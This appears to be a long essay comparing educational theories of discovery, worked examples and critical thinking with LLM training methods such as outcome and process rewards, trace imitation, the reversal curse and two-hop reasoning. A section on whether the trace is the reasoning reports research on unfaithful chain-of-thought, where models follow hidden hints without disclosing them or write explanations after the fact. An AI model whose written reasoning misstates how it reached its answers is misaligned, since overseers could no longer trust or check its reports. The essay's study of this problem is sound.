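Some evidence suggests that people notice related clues more often when they already have an unsolved problem in mind. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people puzzles that depend on a sudden insight, and found that they spontaneously used related clues they met after getting stuck. In a similar earlier experiment, Gick and Holyoak interrupted students' work on the tumour puzzle with the fortress story, but only 35% noticed and used the similarity without a hint, the same share as when the story came first.

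Nearly all the students reasoned from the general's army to the doctor's rays after a hint, so most of those who failed without one were able to draw the analogy. They needed to recognise that the medical puzzle had the same structure as the war story, and more practice at drawing analogies might not have helped them.

### Does it matter who finds the solution?

Many educators think that students understand an idea better, and can use it more widely, if they discover it for themselves. The psychologist Jean Piaget wrote that a child who learns something too early from a teacher never gets to invent it, and so never understands it completely.

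One of Gick and Holyoak's experiments gives some evidence against this. They asked 45 students to work out how the general could capture the fortress, and 22 thought of sending small groups down different roads. Only 9 of these 22 (41%) then solved the second problem with converging rays, although the instructions suggested using the first problem. Of the students who had simply read the general's solution, 76% found the converging rays, even though students who can solve the first problem unaided might be expected to be better than average at the second. Gick and Holyoak suggest that students lost sight of their good idea among the three or so suggestions each made. Some students also had the groups meet near the fortress before attacking, which rays cannot do.

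Mistakes carried over too. Of the 24 students who suggested sending groups to the fortress one after another, 10 later suggested spreading the radiation over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. Spreading it out does not work, because the healthy tissue would still receive as much radiation as the tumour.

In the best-known direct test, *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction* (2004), Klahr and Nigam taught 112 children aged about eight to ten to design fair experiments, in which only one thing varies at a time. The children rolled balls down two ramps and could change the slope, the surface, the length of the run and the type of ball. To find out whether slope mattered, for example, a child had to make one ramp steeper and keep everything else the same.

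Klahr and Nigam gave half of the children direct instruction. The experimenter showed them good and bad comparisons, asked whether each would let them "tell for sure" what made the difference, and explained why. The other children kept designing their own comparisons without teaching or feedback. The researchers set aside eight children who had designed only fair experiments from the start. In a test immediately afterwards, 40 of the 52 instructed children (77%) designed at least three fair experiments out of four, compared with 12 of the 52 in the discovery group (23%).

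A week later, a different experimenter asked the children to criticise two science-fair posters. One was about whether holes in a table-tennis ball affect how far it flies, and the other compared the memories of boys and girls. Klahr and Nigam counted the valid criticisms and also calculated a stricter score that left out comments about controlling variables.

| Children | Number | Average score | Average without comments on controlling variables |
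|---|---|---|---|
| Could already design fair experiments | 8 | 15.1 | 8.1 |
| Discovered how | 12 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| Learned how from instruction | 40 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Did not discover how | 40 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Did not learn how from instruction | 12 | 8.2 | 5.4 |

Children who had mastered the method through instruction did not score significantly below those who had discovered it. Klahr and Nigam concluded that what children learn matters more than how they learn it, which contradicts Piaget. But only 12 children had discovered the method, too few to rule out a real difference. They had also done so without help, so they may have been unusually able.

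The large gap between children who mastered the method and those who did not may mostly reflect differences that existed before the lesson. Klahr and Nigam assigned children to the two teaching conditions at random, so it is safer to compare everyone in each condition. The average score, weighted by the group sizes in the table, is about 11.5 after instruction and 10.2 after discovery. Without the comments on controlling variables, the averages are 7.0 and 6.6. Instruction therefore seems to have helped the children use the method on quite different material, but to have done little to make them better critics of science in general.

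Other researchers asked whether the benefit would last. Kuhn and Dean (2005) pointed out that children who use a strategy when an adult asks for it may not choose it later, and that Klahr and Nigam had not reported whether the children in their study did. Dean and Kuhn (2007), in *Direct instruction vs. discovery*, followed children of the same age for longer and found that direct instruction did less well over time and in new contexts. Yet in an earlier experiment by Zhe Chen and Klahr, children who had received direct instruction still did better than untaught children on a far-transfer test of experimental design seven months later.

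Part of the disagreement is about what "discovery" means. Klahr and Nigam deliberately chose an extreme version, with no questions or feedback from the teacher, which few teachers would use. In a later article for APS, the American Physical Society, Klahr criticised labels like "discovery" as ambiguous and suggested calling lessons Type A, B or C and listing exactly what happens in each.

### The quarrel over guidance

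In 2006 Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued that teachers should fully explain a method to beginners and show them some solved examples before having them practise. People can hold only a little new information in mind at once, so a beginner who searches for a solution by trial and error has little capacity left for learning the method.

Beginners often learn more from studying solved problems than from solving the same problems themselves, which is known as the worked-example effect. John Sweller and Graham Cooper showed this with school algebra in 1985. Students who had studied worked examples solved later problems faster and with fewer mistakes, but only when the new problems had the same structure as the examples. This is evidence of near transfer, and it leaves open whether worked examples help with less familiar problems.

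The 2006 article provoked several replies, some from defenders of problem-based learning, in which students start with a problem and learn what they need to solve it. Sweller, Kirschner and Clark (2007) answered that their critics accepted the worked-example effect but refused to apply it to their own method. They also discussed an experiment the critics had cited, in which students who knew little about osmosis tried to explain why red blood cells burst in pure water and shrink in salt water, then read a text about osmosis. These students did better on a test than students who had discussed an unrelated problem before reading the same text. The experiment suggests that a relevant problem can prepare students to learn from an explanation, but because the other group spent that time on an unrelated problem, it does not show that the relevant problem was a better use of time than more explanation.

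Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, has developed a similar approach called productive failure. Students first try, and usually fail, to solve a problem that requires an idea they have not met. The teacher then discusses their attempts and explains the standard solution. In one of Kapur's lessons, students who have never heard of standard deviation look at how many goals several footballers scored over many seasons and try to invent a measure of who is most consistent. By the time the teacher introduces the formula, they have seen for themselves what is wrong with simpler measures.

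A meta-analysis of 53 studies, with 166 comparisons, found that students who attempted problems before instruction did better on tests of understanding and transfer than students who had instruction first. The average difference was 0.36 standard deviations, which would put a typical student in the problem-first group ahead of about 64% of the other group. The groups differed very little (−0.03) in procedural knowledge, such as carrying out a calculation correctly. The order of teaching may therefore affect whether students understand a method but not how well they can carry it out.

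The advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Studies that followed Kapur's design more closely found larger effects, but these were mostly classroom studies, in which the groups could also differ in other ways, such as having different teachers. The design also includes group work and discussion of students' own solutions, so the order of events is only part of it. The meta-analysis gives a much higher estimate of 0.87 when adjusted for publication bias, but the adjustment method uses only statistically significant results, and 0.36 seems a better guide.

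*Problem-Solving Followed by Instruction* (2020), a doctoral thesis from ETH Zurich, also compared problem solving with other ways of preparing for instruction, including worked examples. Problem solving still led to better results, but the difference was only marginally significant. Much of the benefit might therefore come from preparing students for the explanation, whether or not they fail first. In the thesis's own experiments, students understood more if hints had steered them towards poor solutions than towards good ones. Both groups did better than students who had no hints, so even productive failure seems to work better with guidance.

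The two approaches suit different learners and different material. In the meta-analysis, children in grades two to five did slightly better with instruction first, as did students learning general skills such as how to design a fair experiment. Catherine Chase and Klahr suggest that the second result arises because mistakes in experimental design are harder to notice. A student who invents a bad measure of consistency can often see that it gives silly answers, but a child who changes three things at once and sends the ball a long way may think the experiment went well, because the result doesn't show that the comparison was unfair. In 2020, Greg Ashman and colleagues found signs that the advantage of starting with problems shrinks as the material becomes more complex.

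Kirschner, Sweller and Clark are right that beginners should not have to work everything out alone, and Kapur does not ask beginners to do so. They disagree with him mostly about when teachers should explain. Both sides expect students to eventually learn a correct method and why it works.

### General reasoning and knowledge of a subject

Thorndike and Woodworth doubted that general mental skills exist. They called the "observation of animals" a mythological entity, because someone who notices one kind of detail may miss another. They cited Naomi Norsworthy's finding that people who spotted misspelled words accurately were no more accurate than others at multiplication.

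Daniel Willingham, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, took a milder view in a 2007 article. He argued that critical thinking depends on knowledge of the subject, unlike riding a bicycle, which people can do anywhere once they have learned. People tend to notice a problem's surface details, and they need to know the subject well to see the structure underneath. A student may know to look at an issue from several sides, but cannot do so without knowing enough to say what the sides are. The tumour experiments fit this explanation, since students who were thinking about medicine rarely thought of an army.

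If Willingham is right, separate courses in critical thinking should achieve little. Philip Abrami and colleagues tested this in 2008 by pooling 117 studies of attempts to teach critical thinking. Students gained an average of 0.34 standard deviations on measures of the skill, and a larger review by the same group in 2015 found a similar average of 0.30. In the 2008 review, students gained most (0.94) when they learned general principles explicitly and also applied them within a subject, and least (0.09) when teachers relied on demanding subject matter and never made the principles explicit.

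These results count against the strongest form of Willingham's view, because general instruction helped and subject knowledge alone did not produce critical thinking. They also partly support him, because general principles worked best when combined with a subject. The comparison is between different studies, though, and the kinds of course may have differed in other ways, such as how well the teachers were trained. A better score on a critical-thinking test also does not count as far transfer if the questions resemble the course exercises.

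The method of controlling variables is a good candidate for a general reasoning skill. The children who learned it on ramps could use the same rule to criticise posters about a catapult and about memory. But a child can know the rule without knowing which variables to control. To criticise the memory poster, a child has to think of something that could have affected how much people remembered besides whether they were boys or girls, such as their age or how familiar the objects were, and that takes some knowledge of memory.

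## Which training method corresponds to which side of the dispute

A developer can use correct answers either as text for the model to copy or as a key for marking the model's own work, and can use reasoning in the same two ways. Matching training on answers with Goldman and training on reasoning with Siegel is therefore too simple, because it doesn't separate what a learner is given from what someone checks. A teacher, for example, can show a class how to solve a problem and then mark only the final answers, or can mark every line of the students' work without first showing them a method.

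The table shows where the four training methods fall, each with its nearest equivalent in a classroom.

| | Answers | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Given to the learner to copy | SFT on bare answers: a pupil memorises a list of answers | SFT on reasoning traces: a pupil studies worked examples |
| Used to check the learner's own work | Outcome reward: a pupil works alone and finds out only whether each answer was right | Process reward: a teacher marks every line of a pupil's working |

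Developers can combine these methods, as Hou and colleagues did when they checked only the final answers of the solutions they gave their model to copy.

Of the four methods, only copying bare answers resembles telling pupils the truth and doing nothing more. An early checkers program, which Arthur Samuel described in 1959, shows the weakness of learning this way. It learned by rote, saving the board positions it met along with their scores. Kodelja (2019), in *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?*, quotes Samuel's finding that the program soon imitated master play in the opening but was always poor in the middle game, where positions are usually new rather than repeated from earlier games. A version that learned to generalise had weak openings and a good middle game. A neural network that learns to copy answers does more than store them, so it will not necessarily fail in the same way.

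An outcome reward is more like discovery with an answer key. The model has to find its own way to 12, with even less help than a pupil who can look up the 12 in the key and work backwards. It gets less feedback than the people who estimated areas for Thorndike and Woodworth, but more than the children in Klahr and Nigam's discovery group, who got none. The model has also read a great deal of solved arithmetic before it starts, so it resembles a pupil practising after many lessons more than a child inventing a method.

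Training a model to imitate reasoning traces is more like direct instruction in a procedure. Worked examples are probably the closest match, since a trace may contain only the steps, without the questions and explanations a teacher would add.

These resemblances are too loose to predict which method will work best. The argument for explaining things to beginners depends on people's limited working memory, whereas an unsuccessful search by a model only uses up computing time.

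### Rewards and aims

Goldman and Siegel disagree about the aim of education, so their dispute corresponds most closely to the choice of reward, which defines what counts as success. An outcome reward gives credit for true answers, which fits Goldman's view that reasoning is a means to them. A process reward gives credit for the reasoning itself, as Siegel would. Both could approve of imitation, Goldman if copying worked solutions led to more true answers later, and Siegel as a stage on the way to independent judgement.

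The match is imperfect even for the rewards, because each step in a mathematical trace is a claim that can be true or false. The lucky mask solution includes the claim that there are "2 days in a day", and a veritist can object to that because it is false. The two views lead to different judgments only when good reasoning reaches a false conclusion. This hardly ever happens in arithmetic, where the answer is right if every step is. It can happen in medicine, where a doctor may reason well from misleading symptoms. It can also seem to happen in training if the answer key is wrong. An outcome reward then penalizes a sound trace, while a process reward can still give it credit.

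Philosophers and computer scientists have applied theories of knowledge to language models, but mostly to ask whether a finished model knows anything. *Pramana* (2026) comes closer to the choice of training method. It fine-tunes models on Navya-Nyaya, a classical Indian theory of knowledge, on the grounds that knowledge requires justification as well as true belief. It also argues that process reward models check the steps of a solution without enforcing rigour in how the model acquired and justified its claims. Nobody seems to have compared outcome and process rewards with Goldman's and Siegel's aims, so the comparison has to be argued from two separate literatures. The best way to test it is to check which arguments about education still hold when the learner is a model.

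### Two traces with one answer

In training, Siegel's Maria and Mario correspond to two traces that both reach the answer 12, one through sound reasoning and the other by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) describes each attempt with two yes-or-no values, one for whether the reasoning is accurate and complete and one for whether the answer is right. An outcome reward uses only the value for the answer, so both traces get the same score.

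Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, of which three are sound, one is lucky and four are wrong. Under an outcome reward, four attempts score 1 and four score 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The lucky attempt has an advantage of

$$\frac{1 - 0.5}{0.5} = +1,$$

exactly the same as a sound one. If only sound traces earn the reward, the mean falls to 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation to $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. The advantages are then

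$$\frac{1 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx +1.29 \quad \text{(sound)}, \qquad \frac{0 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx -0.77 \quad \text{(lucky or wrong)}.$$

A developer could also follow Siegel's later view that education has both aims, and give one point for a right answer and another for a sound reasoning trace. The table compares the three schemes.

| Attempts | Number | Advantage if right answers earn the reward | Advantage if sound traces earn the reward | Advantage if each earns a point |
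|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3 | +1 | +1.29 | +1.21 |
| Lucky | 1 | +1 | −0.77 | +0.13 |
| Wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.77 | −0.94 |

Rewarding only sound reasoning traces distinguishes Maria from Mario, but it gives Mario's right answer no more reward than a wrong one. The combined reward scores all three kinds of attempt differently, and training barely encourages or discourages Mario's lucky attempt. If more attempts in the group were sound, the lucky one would score below the group's average and training would discourage it.

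Much of this luck cancels out over many attempts, as misplaced credit for single steps does. Suppose the lucky attempt and the four wrong ones all came from guessing. The average advantage of a guess is then (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, compared with +1 for the sound method, so training discourages guessing overall even though it reinforced one guess. Over many attempts, rewarding outcomes amounts to testing a method's reliability, which fits Goldman's theory of justification.

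But a method can be reliable on the training questions without being sound. A model that adds where it should multiply will still correctly count the apples in two bags of two. If every training question involved two bags of two, it would answer them all correctly. Goldman could call the method unreliable only by also considering questions that weren't in the training.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tested Mario's kind of luck experimentally. It gave two language models questions that were missing a piece of information the models could look up. Each question had two versions that looked identical to the model, and the same unsupported answer was right in one version and wrong in the other. In 21 of 64 cases, the model answered without looking up the information, and was right by accident 11 times and wrong 10 times. A control program that had no access to the right answers detected the lack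 of support and requested the missing evidence. This corrected all ten wrong answers and left the eleven right ones unchanged, but now supported by evidence. An outcome reward would have given full marks to the eleven answers that were right by accident and none to the ten wrong ones, although the model had made the same mistake each time.

### With and without an answer key

Siegel argues that teachers cannot aim at truth directly, because their only access to it is through reasons. A developer with an answer key can use a program to compare each attempt with the correct answer, without weighing any reasons. BonJour remarks that justification matters less when the truth is available some other way, and that applies here. The fallibility argument therefore gives little reason to prefer process rewards for school mathematics.

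After training, the model no longer has an answer key. People ask it questions because they do not have the answers, so it has to work them out, as Siegel's students do. This shows that a model needs to reason well, which Goldman would accept, but it does not show that the developer has to reward the reasoning, since rewarding correct answers may be enough to produce good reasoning.

For some questions, such as whether a company should open a second factory or a city should build a tram line, a developer has no answer key even in training. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) considers cases where a correct answer may be unavailable or even undefined. It evaluates a recommendation by its degree of warrant, which it treats as distinct from truth. Drawing on Robert Nozick and Keith DeRose, it counts support as stronger if it persists across a wider range of relevant circumstances.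 For example, the case for the tram line would have more warrant if it held up under several forecasts of passenger numbers than if it depended on one. A developer who trains a model to give such advice has to judge how well the advice is supported, so Siegel's argument applies again.

The objection that critical thinking is fallible too also applies to training on reasoning. Someone has to decide which arguments are good, and a model may learn to write arguments that please the judge. Answer keys also contain errors, but a sum is usually much easier to verify than the case for building a tram line.

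### What a right answer in training is worth

The developer already knows the answers to the training questions, such as that the man uses 12 masks, so a model's attempt at one matters only for how it affects the model's later answers.

The swamping problem for Goldman is to explain what good reasoning can add to the value of a belief that is already true. Most of this difficulty disappears in training, because the developer gains nothing from the present answer being true. Goldman and Olsson's solution is then enough, since it says that a reliable method is valuable for the right answers it will produce later.

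Goldman and Olsson's solution fits models better than people in one respect, because a reward directly makes a model more likely to reuse the method that earned it. Unfortunately, this includes methods that reached the right answer by luck. Goldman and Olsson also assume that a reliable method will stay reliable, and this assumption is weak when the new questions differ from the old ones. If sound methods keep working on unfamiliar questions and unsound ones do not, even a developer who cares only about right answers has a reason to care about sound traces.

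Siegel thinks good reasoning is valuable even apart from the true beliefs it produces. Marabini and Moretti used the case of Maria in the Matrix to isolate this value. The equivalent for a language model would be one that reasoned impeccably and got every question wrong. A developer interested only in answers would have no use for that model, even if a teacher might value Maria's reasoning. In tutoring, sound reasoning is worth something even when the answer is already right, because pupils read the steps. But a veritist can explain this by the true beliefs that the pupils will gain.

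Siegel's argument about brainwashing is harder to apply to models. It relies on a distinction between teaching and methods that bypass the pupil's judgement. All four training methods change the numbers inside a model directly, without its agreement, so they resemble the imaginary drug for learning numerical data more than they resemble lessons. The moral objection applies only if models have interests that this could harm. The point about deception does apply, because a model that copies a bad argument for a true conclusion also learns the bad argument.

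### Whether models have beliefs

The comparison so far has assumed that a model's answers are enough like beliefs for the same arguments to apply. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, hold that models lack belief, justification and the ability to evaluate truth. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 54% said that current models do not know things and 11% said that they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes.

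Whether a model has beliefs may depend on how its developers trained it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, start from the idea that a belief is defective if it is false. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. Pretraining selects a model's internal states for how well they help predict text. By that standard, a state that represented the world falsely would not be defective if it improved the predictions. So even if a pretrained model represents the world, it may have no beliefs about it.

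Hofweber and colleagues think that later training can supply what is missing. If people reward a model for truthful replies, training selects its internal states partly because they help make replies truthful, so truth becomes part of their function. A reward for matching a correct answer seems to meet this condition at least as well, since a human rater may reward a reply that only sounds true. On this account, rewarding correct answers, which suits Goldman's view, could also help give a model beliefs in the first place. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that careful selection of the pretraining text might also work.

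If models have beliefs, those beliefs can be inconsistent. When Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, it answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. One definition of knowledge requires only true belief, but it counts something as a belief only if it is consistent with everything else the model believes. By that definition, the model did not know that platypuses are mammals. But when asked for a step-by-step explanation, it listed the features that make platypuses mammals and acknowledged that they lack some typical ones. This was enough for knowledge under a definition that requires justification and is less strict about belief. Goldman treats true belief as the less demanding standard in schools, but it was harder for this model to meet.

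### Whether models have reasons

Siegel's side of the dispute requires more than belief, because critical thinkers must be guided by reasons. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, survey several accounts of what this involves. On Paul Boghossian's account, people make an inference only if they take their premises to justify the conclusion. If this requires beliefs and an appreciation of how they support one another, it is doubtful that models reason at all. Many philosophers think such accounts are too demanding, since they also seem to exclude animals and unconscious human reasoning. These philosophers ask instead whether a system uses a general procedure that works the same way whatever the subject.

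There is some evidence that neural networks can learn procedures of this kind. Millière and Buckner describe a network trained to track variables in simple programs. It first used shortcuts that depended on the content, then learned a general method. In another study, language models had a general mechanism for syllogisms, but knowledge of the world could override it when the two conflicted. In Siegel's terms, this is the ability without the disposition. Likewise, people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable.

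Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models come close to reliabilist justification but not to reflective justification, which requires understanding why something is true. If this is right, Goldman's standard can apply to models but Siegel's cannot. Hila attributes this to models reliably passing on information whose basis people have already established. That account fits recalling the capital of France better than solving a new problem. Millière and Buckner report that the best models can solve advanced competition problems that require valid step-by-step proofs. Anyone can examine the reasons a proof gives, but writing one does not show that the model understands it.

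There is a similar disagreement about what counts as learning. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, whom Kodelja discusses, say that real learning must end in a true belief, with a cogent justification that the learner can express. They think most machine learning fails that standard. Kodelja replies that it is still learning, as rote learning and animal learning are, though not of the highest kind. This disagreement matters less for the choice of training method than it may seem, because Goldman's case for reasoning depends only on the model's methods carrying over from one question to the next, whether or not that is called learning.

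### Whether the trace is the reasoning

Siegel wants students to believe things because of good reasons, not just to be able to recite good reasons for what they believe. Philosophers call the connection between a belief and its grounds the basing relation. A pupil who guesses an answer and then makes up plausible working lacks this connection. A teacher who marks the working may never notice, and a developer may miss the same problem in a model, because process rewards apply to the text the model writes and not to the computation behind it.

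*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested a model on tasks where measurements could show whether its explanations were right. One task was to make programs run faster by changing how a compiler translated them into machine instructions. For one program, the model recommended a change to reduce failed lookups in the processor's fast memory. The program ran faster, but for a different reason. Overall, the model's explanations were right only 41% of the time, while its changes succeeded 72% of the time. When the task was to adjust the settings for training a neural network, its explanations were right 90% of the time, but its changes helped only 60% of the time.

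Chacón Sartori compares the successes with the compiler to lucky true beliefs. In Sosa's terms, they were accurate but did not come from competence. That seems too harsh, because Chacón Sartori's own theory is that the model had picked up good rules of thumb from its training text. Success that comes from a good rule of thumb is not luck, even if the model describes the rule wrongly. A reliabilist could say that the model was justified but bad at explaining itself. The experiments show that a model's explanations and decisions can differ in quality, but two tasks are too few to show how often they do.

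Other researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure. When someone adds a misleading hint to a question, the model changes its answer to match the hint, but its trace stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from correctness. A trace that contains a mistake is still faithful if the model reasoned that way.

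Even when the steps agree with one another, the trace may be genuine step-by-step reasoning or an explanation after the fact, according to *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026). A stricter test is to change an intermediate step and see whether the answer changes. If someone changed the man's 6 masks a day to 7 and the model still wrote 12, the model was probably not using that step.

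A process reward could therefore train a model to write like Maria while it still got its answers some other way. The risk is probably greatest on easy problems, which a model can solve without writing anything down. Millière and Buckner note that writing out steps lets models solve problems they could not solve in a single pass. On those problems, at least some of the text must help the model reach the answer, but it may not help in the way it appears to. They also cite experiments in which models did better after training on traces that were invalid or even nonsensical.

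### Autonomy

Siegel also values critical thinking because it makes students independent. He quotes Scheffler's advice to "surrender the idea of shaping or molding the mind of the pupil". A developer cannot follow this advice, since training consists of shaping the model. This is true even with a process reward, because whoever grades the steps sets the standard of good reasoning. A student can reject a teacher's standards for good reasons, but a model that departed from the grader's standards during training would lose reward, even if its own standards were better.

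Teachers also praise and correct pupils' reasoning, so the contrast between pupils and language models is not absolute. But Siegel wants education to leave students free to judge and act for themselves. According to Millière and Buckner's survey, language models have very limited agency. They mostly need someone to prompt them, and their designers usually set their goals.

Respect for pupils' independence is a reason to teach them critical thinking even if they would learn more truths without it. If models have no independence to respect, that reason does not apply to them. A developer can still want a model to reason soundly, so that people can follow and check its reasoning or because sound reasoning leads to more right answers on new questions.

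## Training on answers compared with training on written-out reasoning

The most direct way to teach a language model a fact is to fine-tune it on sentences that state it. The model can then usually repeat the fact and answer direct questions about it, but often fails to draw conclusions from the fact.

### Reversed facts

In 2024, Berglund and colleagues described a failure they called the reversal curse. They fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*." A model that had learned this sentence could describe Daphne Barrington but could not name the director of *A Journey Through Time*.

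SFT trains a model to predict each token from the text before it. If the name always comes before the description, the model is trained to predict the description from the name, but never the reverse.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had to pick the right name out of four. After fine-tuning, the model was almost never right, although guessing would have given 25%. It tended to pick wrong names that it had been trained to write in other sentences, so the score somewhat exaggerates the problem. When the researchers put the training sentences in the prompt instead, the model made the inference correctly nearly every time.

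Fine-tuning works a little better when the facts support one another. Lampinen and colleagues also built a set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the real words with nonsense ones, so that "gruds are a type of abmes" stood for "dogs are a type of mammal". The fine-tuned model could reverse some of these facts, perhaps because it could also infer the answer from related facts.

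A developer can also work out the consequences of the training facts before fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues showed a model the whole training set, asked it to write down what followed, and added the results to the training data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well on the reversed questions about celebrities as it had with the sentences in its prompt. But this seems to give the model more facts without teaching it to draw conclusions. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Gemini 2.5 Flash two sets of facts and added the consequences for only one of them. On the other set, the model did no better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

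Other changes to training also weaken the reversal curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the mix of training data and raised a small model's success on reversed facts from near zero to 50%. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, found that models trained from scratch on a network of related facts could infer reversed facts they had never seen. Still, a model that answers in both directions may not have learned the two directions as one fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined the internals of models whose training had overcome the curse and found signs that they stored each direction separately.

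### Combining two facts

Questions that require two facts show more clearly what written reasoning adds. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models pairs of invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the 693 pairs, the training also included the two-step question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?), answered both directly and with the reasoning written out. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts.

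When the researchers tested those 243 pairs, the models recalled the separate facts and did well on the two-step questions when they wrote out the reasoning. When the models had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Once a model has written that Russ is married to Hay, it only has to produce Hay's birthplace, which it was trained to do.

Answering at once is harder because a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, passes text through a fixed sequence of layers to produce each token. The model must identify Hay in an earlier layer and find Hay's birthplace in a later one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied this in small transformers that they trained from scratch on made-up facts. The models could use a fact as the second step only if they had used it that way in another two-step question during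 training. If a fact had appeared only on its own in training, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers learned only to pass it on. The upper layers then could not carry out the second step when a question required it.

Storing the facts in the right layers does not seem to be enough. Balesni and colleagues forced one model to learn the second facts in its later layers, and it still failed. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a looped design, which runs the text through the same layers twice. But *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) found that a looped transformer answered almost no such questions when trained to predict every token, as language models are. The paper's new design answered nearly all of them when trained to predict only the answers, but when it was trained on every token, its accuracy rose and then declined.

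These failures are partly due to the artificial facts. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained could often combine two facts without writing out any reasoning if one of the facts came from pretraining. A LessWrong post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models on facts they already knew, with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%.

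Large models can therefore combine facts without writing out their reasoning, but much less reliably than they can recall each fact. Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to write long reasoning about facts it had learned, partly by imitation and partly by rewarding correct answers. It then answered questions that combine two facts about as well as when all the facts were in its prompt. The improvement carried over to a set of facts it had never practised reasoning about. Strict reversals remained hard, because no intermediate fact leads from a description back to a name. The model could only think of possible names and check each one against what it remembered, which it did unreliably. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also reports that thinking before answering can ease the reversal curse, and suggests that it helps models recall facts as well as reason from them.

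### Answers and traces for the same problems

The experiments on stated facts teach a model premises and then test whether it can draw conclusions. A developer can also train a model on the conclusions, giving it many questions with their answers and hoping that it works out how to get from one to the other. *Beyond In-Distribution Success* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with training on full reasoning traces for the same problems.

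They used three kinds of problem. One asks for the length of the longest increasing sequence that can be picked out of a list of numbers in order. Another asks how many ways there are to reach the end of a path in steps of one, two or three squares when some squares are forbidden. The third kind gives some data about quantities and asks the model to recover the equations that connect them. For example:

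- When there is 1 cheetah, there are 6 condors.
- When there are 3 cheetahs, there are 12 condors.
- The relation is linear. How many condors are there when there are 5 cheetahs?

A model trained only on answers sees this question followed by "18". A model trained on traces also sees how to get there. The trace lists the variables and notes that a line through two quantities has two unknown coefficients, so it takes two data points to find them. It writes the relation as

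$$\text{condors} = K_1 \times \text{cheetahs} + K_2,$$

which gives $6 = K_1 + K_2$ and $12 = 3K_1 + K_2$. Eliminating $K_1$ gives $K_2 = 3$, and so $K_1 = 3$. The trace then states the recovered equation again and puts in the new number: 3 × 5 + 3 = 18.

For the equations, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a small pretrained model. For the other two tasks, they trained even smaller transformers from scratch. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The new problems differed from the training problems in the number of variables and equations, or in the length of the lists and paths.

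| Task | Trained on answers, familiar problems | Trained on answers, new problems | Trained on traces, familiar problems | Trained on traces, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing sequence | 97 | 14 | 99.5 | 75 |
| Counting paths | 83 | 21 | 100 | 81 |
| Equations, test A | 39 | 2 | 100 | 96 |
| Equations, test B | 49 | 13 | 95 | 91 |

Wang and colleagues describe the answer-trained models as nearly perfect on familiar problems. That is true for the increasing sequences, and it became true for the paths with up to 10 million training examples, while accuracy on new problems stayed at about 30%. These models resemble pupils who memorized answers to a fixed set of questions. On the equations, though, the answer-trained model solved fewer than half of even the familiar problems. It had mostly failed to learn any method, even a narrow one, probably because an answer like "18" gives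 so little indication of how it was reached.

The scoring, if anything, favoured the model trained on answers, since the model trained on traces also had to get its intermediate results right. But the trace-trained model learns from more information and can also write down intermediate results during the test, while the answer-trained model has to produce 18 straight away. Some of the gap may therefore come from writing out steps during the test rather than from better training.

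### Why the steps help

The increasing-sequence task shows how a trace can make a new problem familiar. For the list 48, 49, 26, 47, the trace goes through the numbers in order and records the length of the longest increasing sequence ending at each one: 1 for 48, 2 for 49 (after 48), 1 for 26, and 2 for 47 (after 26). It also keeps track of the greatest length so far, which gives the answer, 2.

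The models were trained on lists of 4 and 16 numbers and tested on lists of 10, a length new to all of them. The first ten lines of a trace for 16 numbers are also a complete trace for a list of 10, so training on traces covers every line the model needs for the test. Training on answers provides only the result for all 16 numbers.

The result shows only near transfer. The test size, 10, lies between 4 and 16, so the test required nothing that the longer traces had not already demonstrated.

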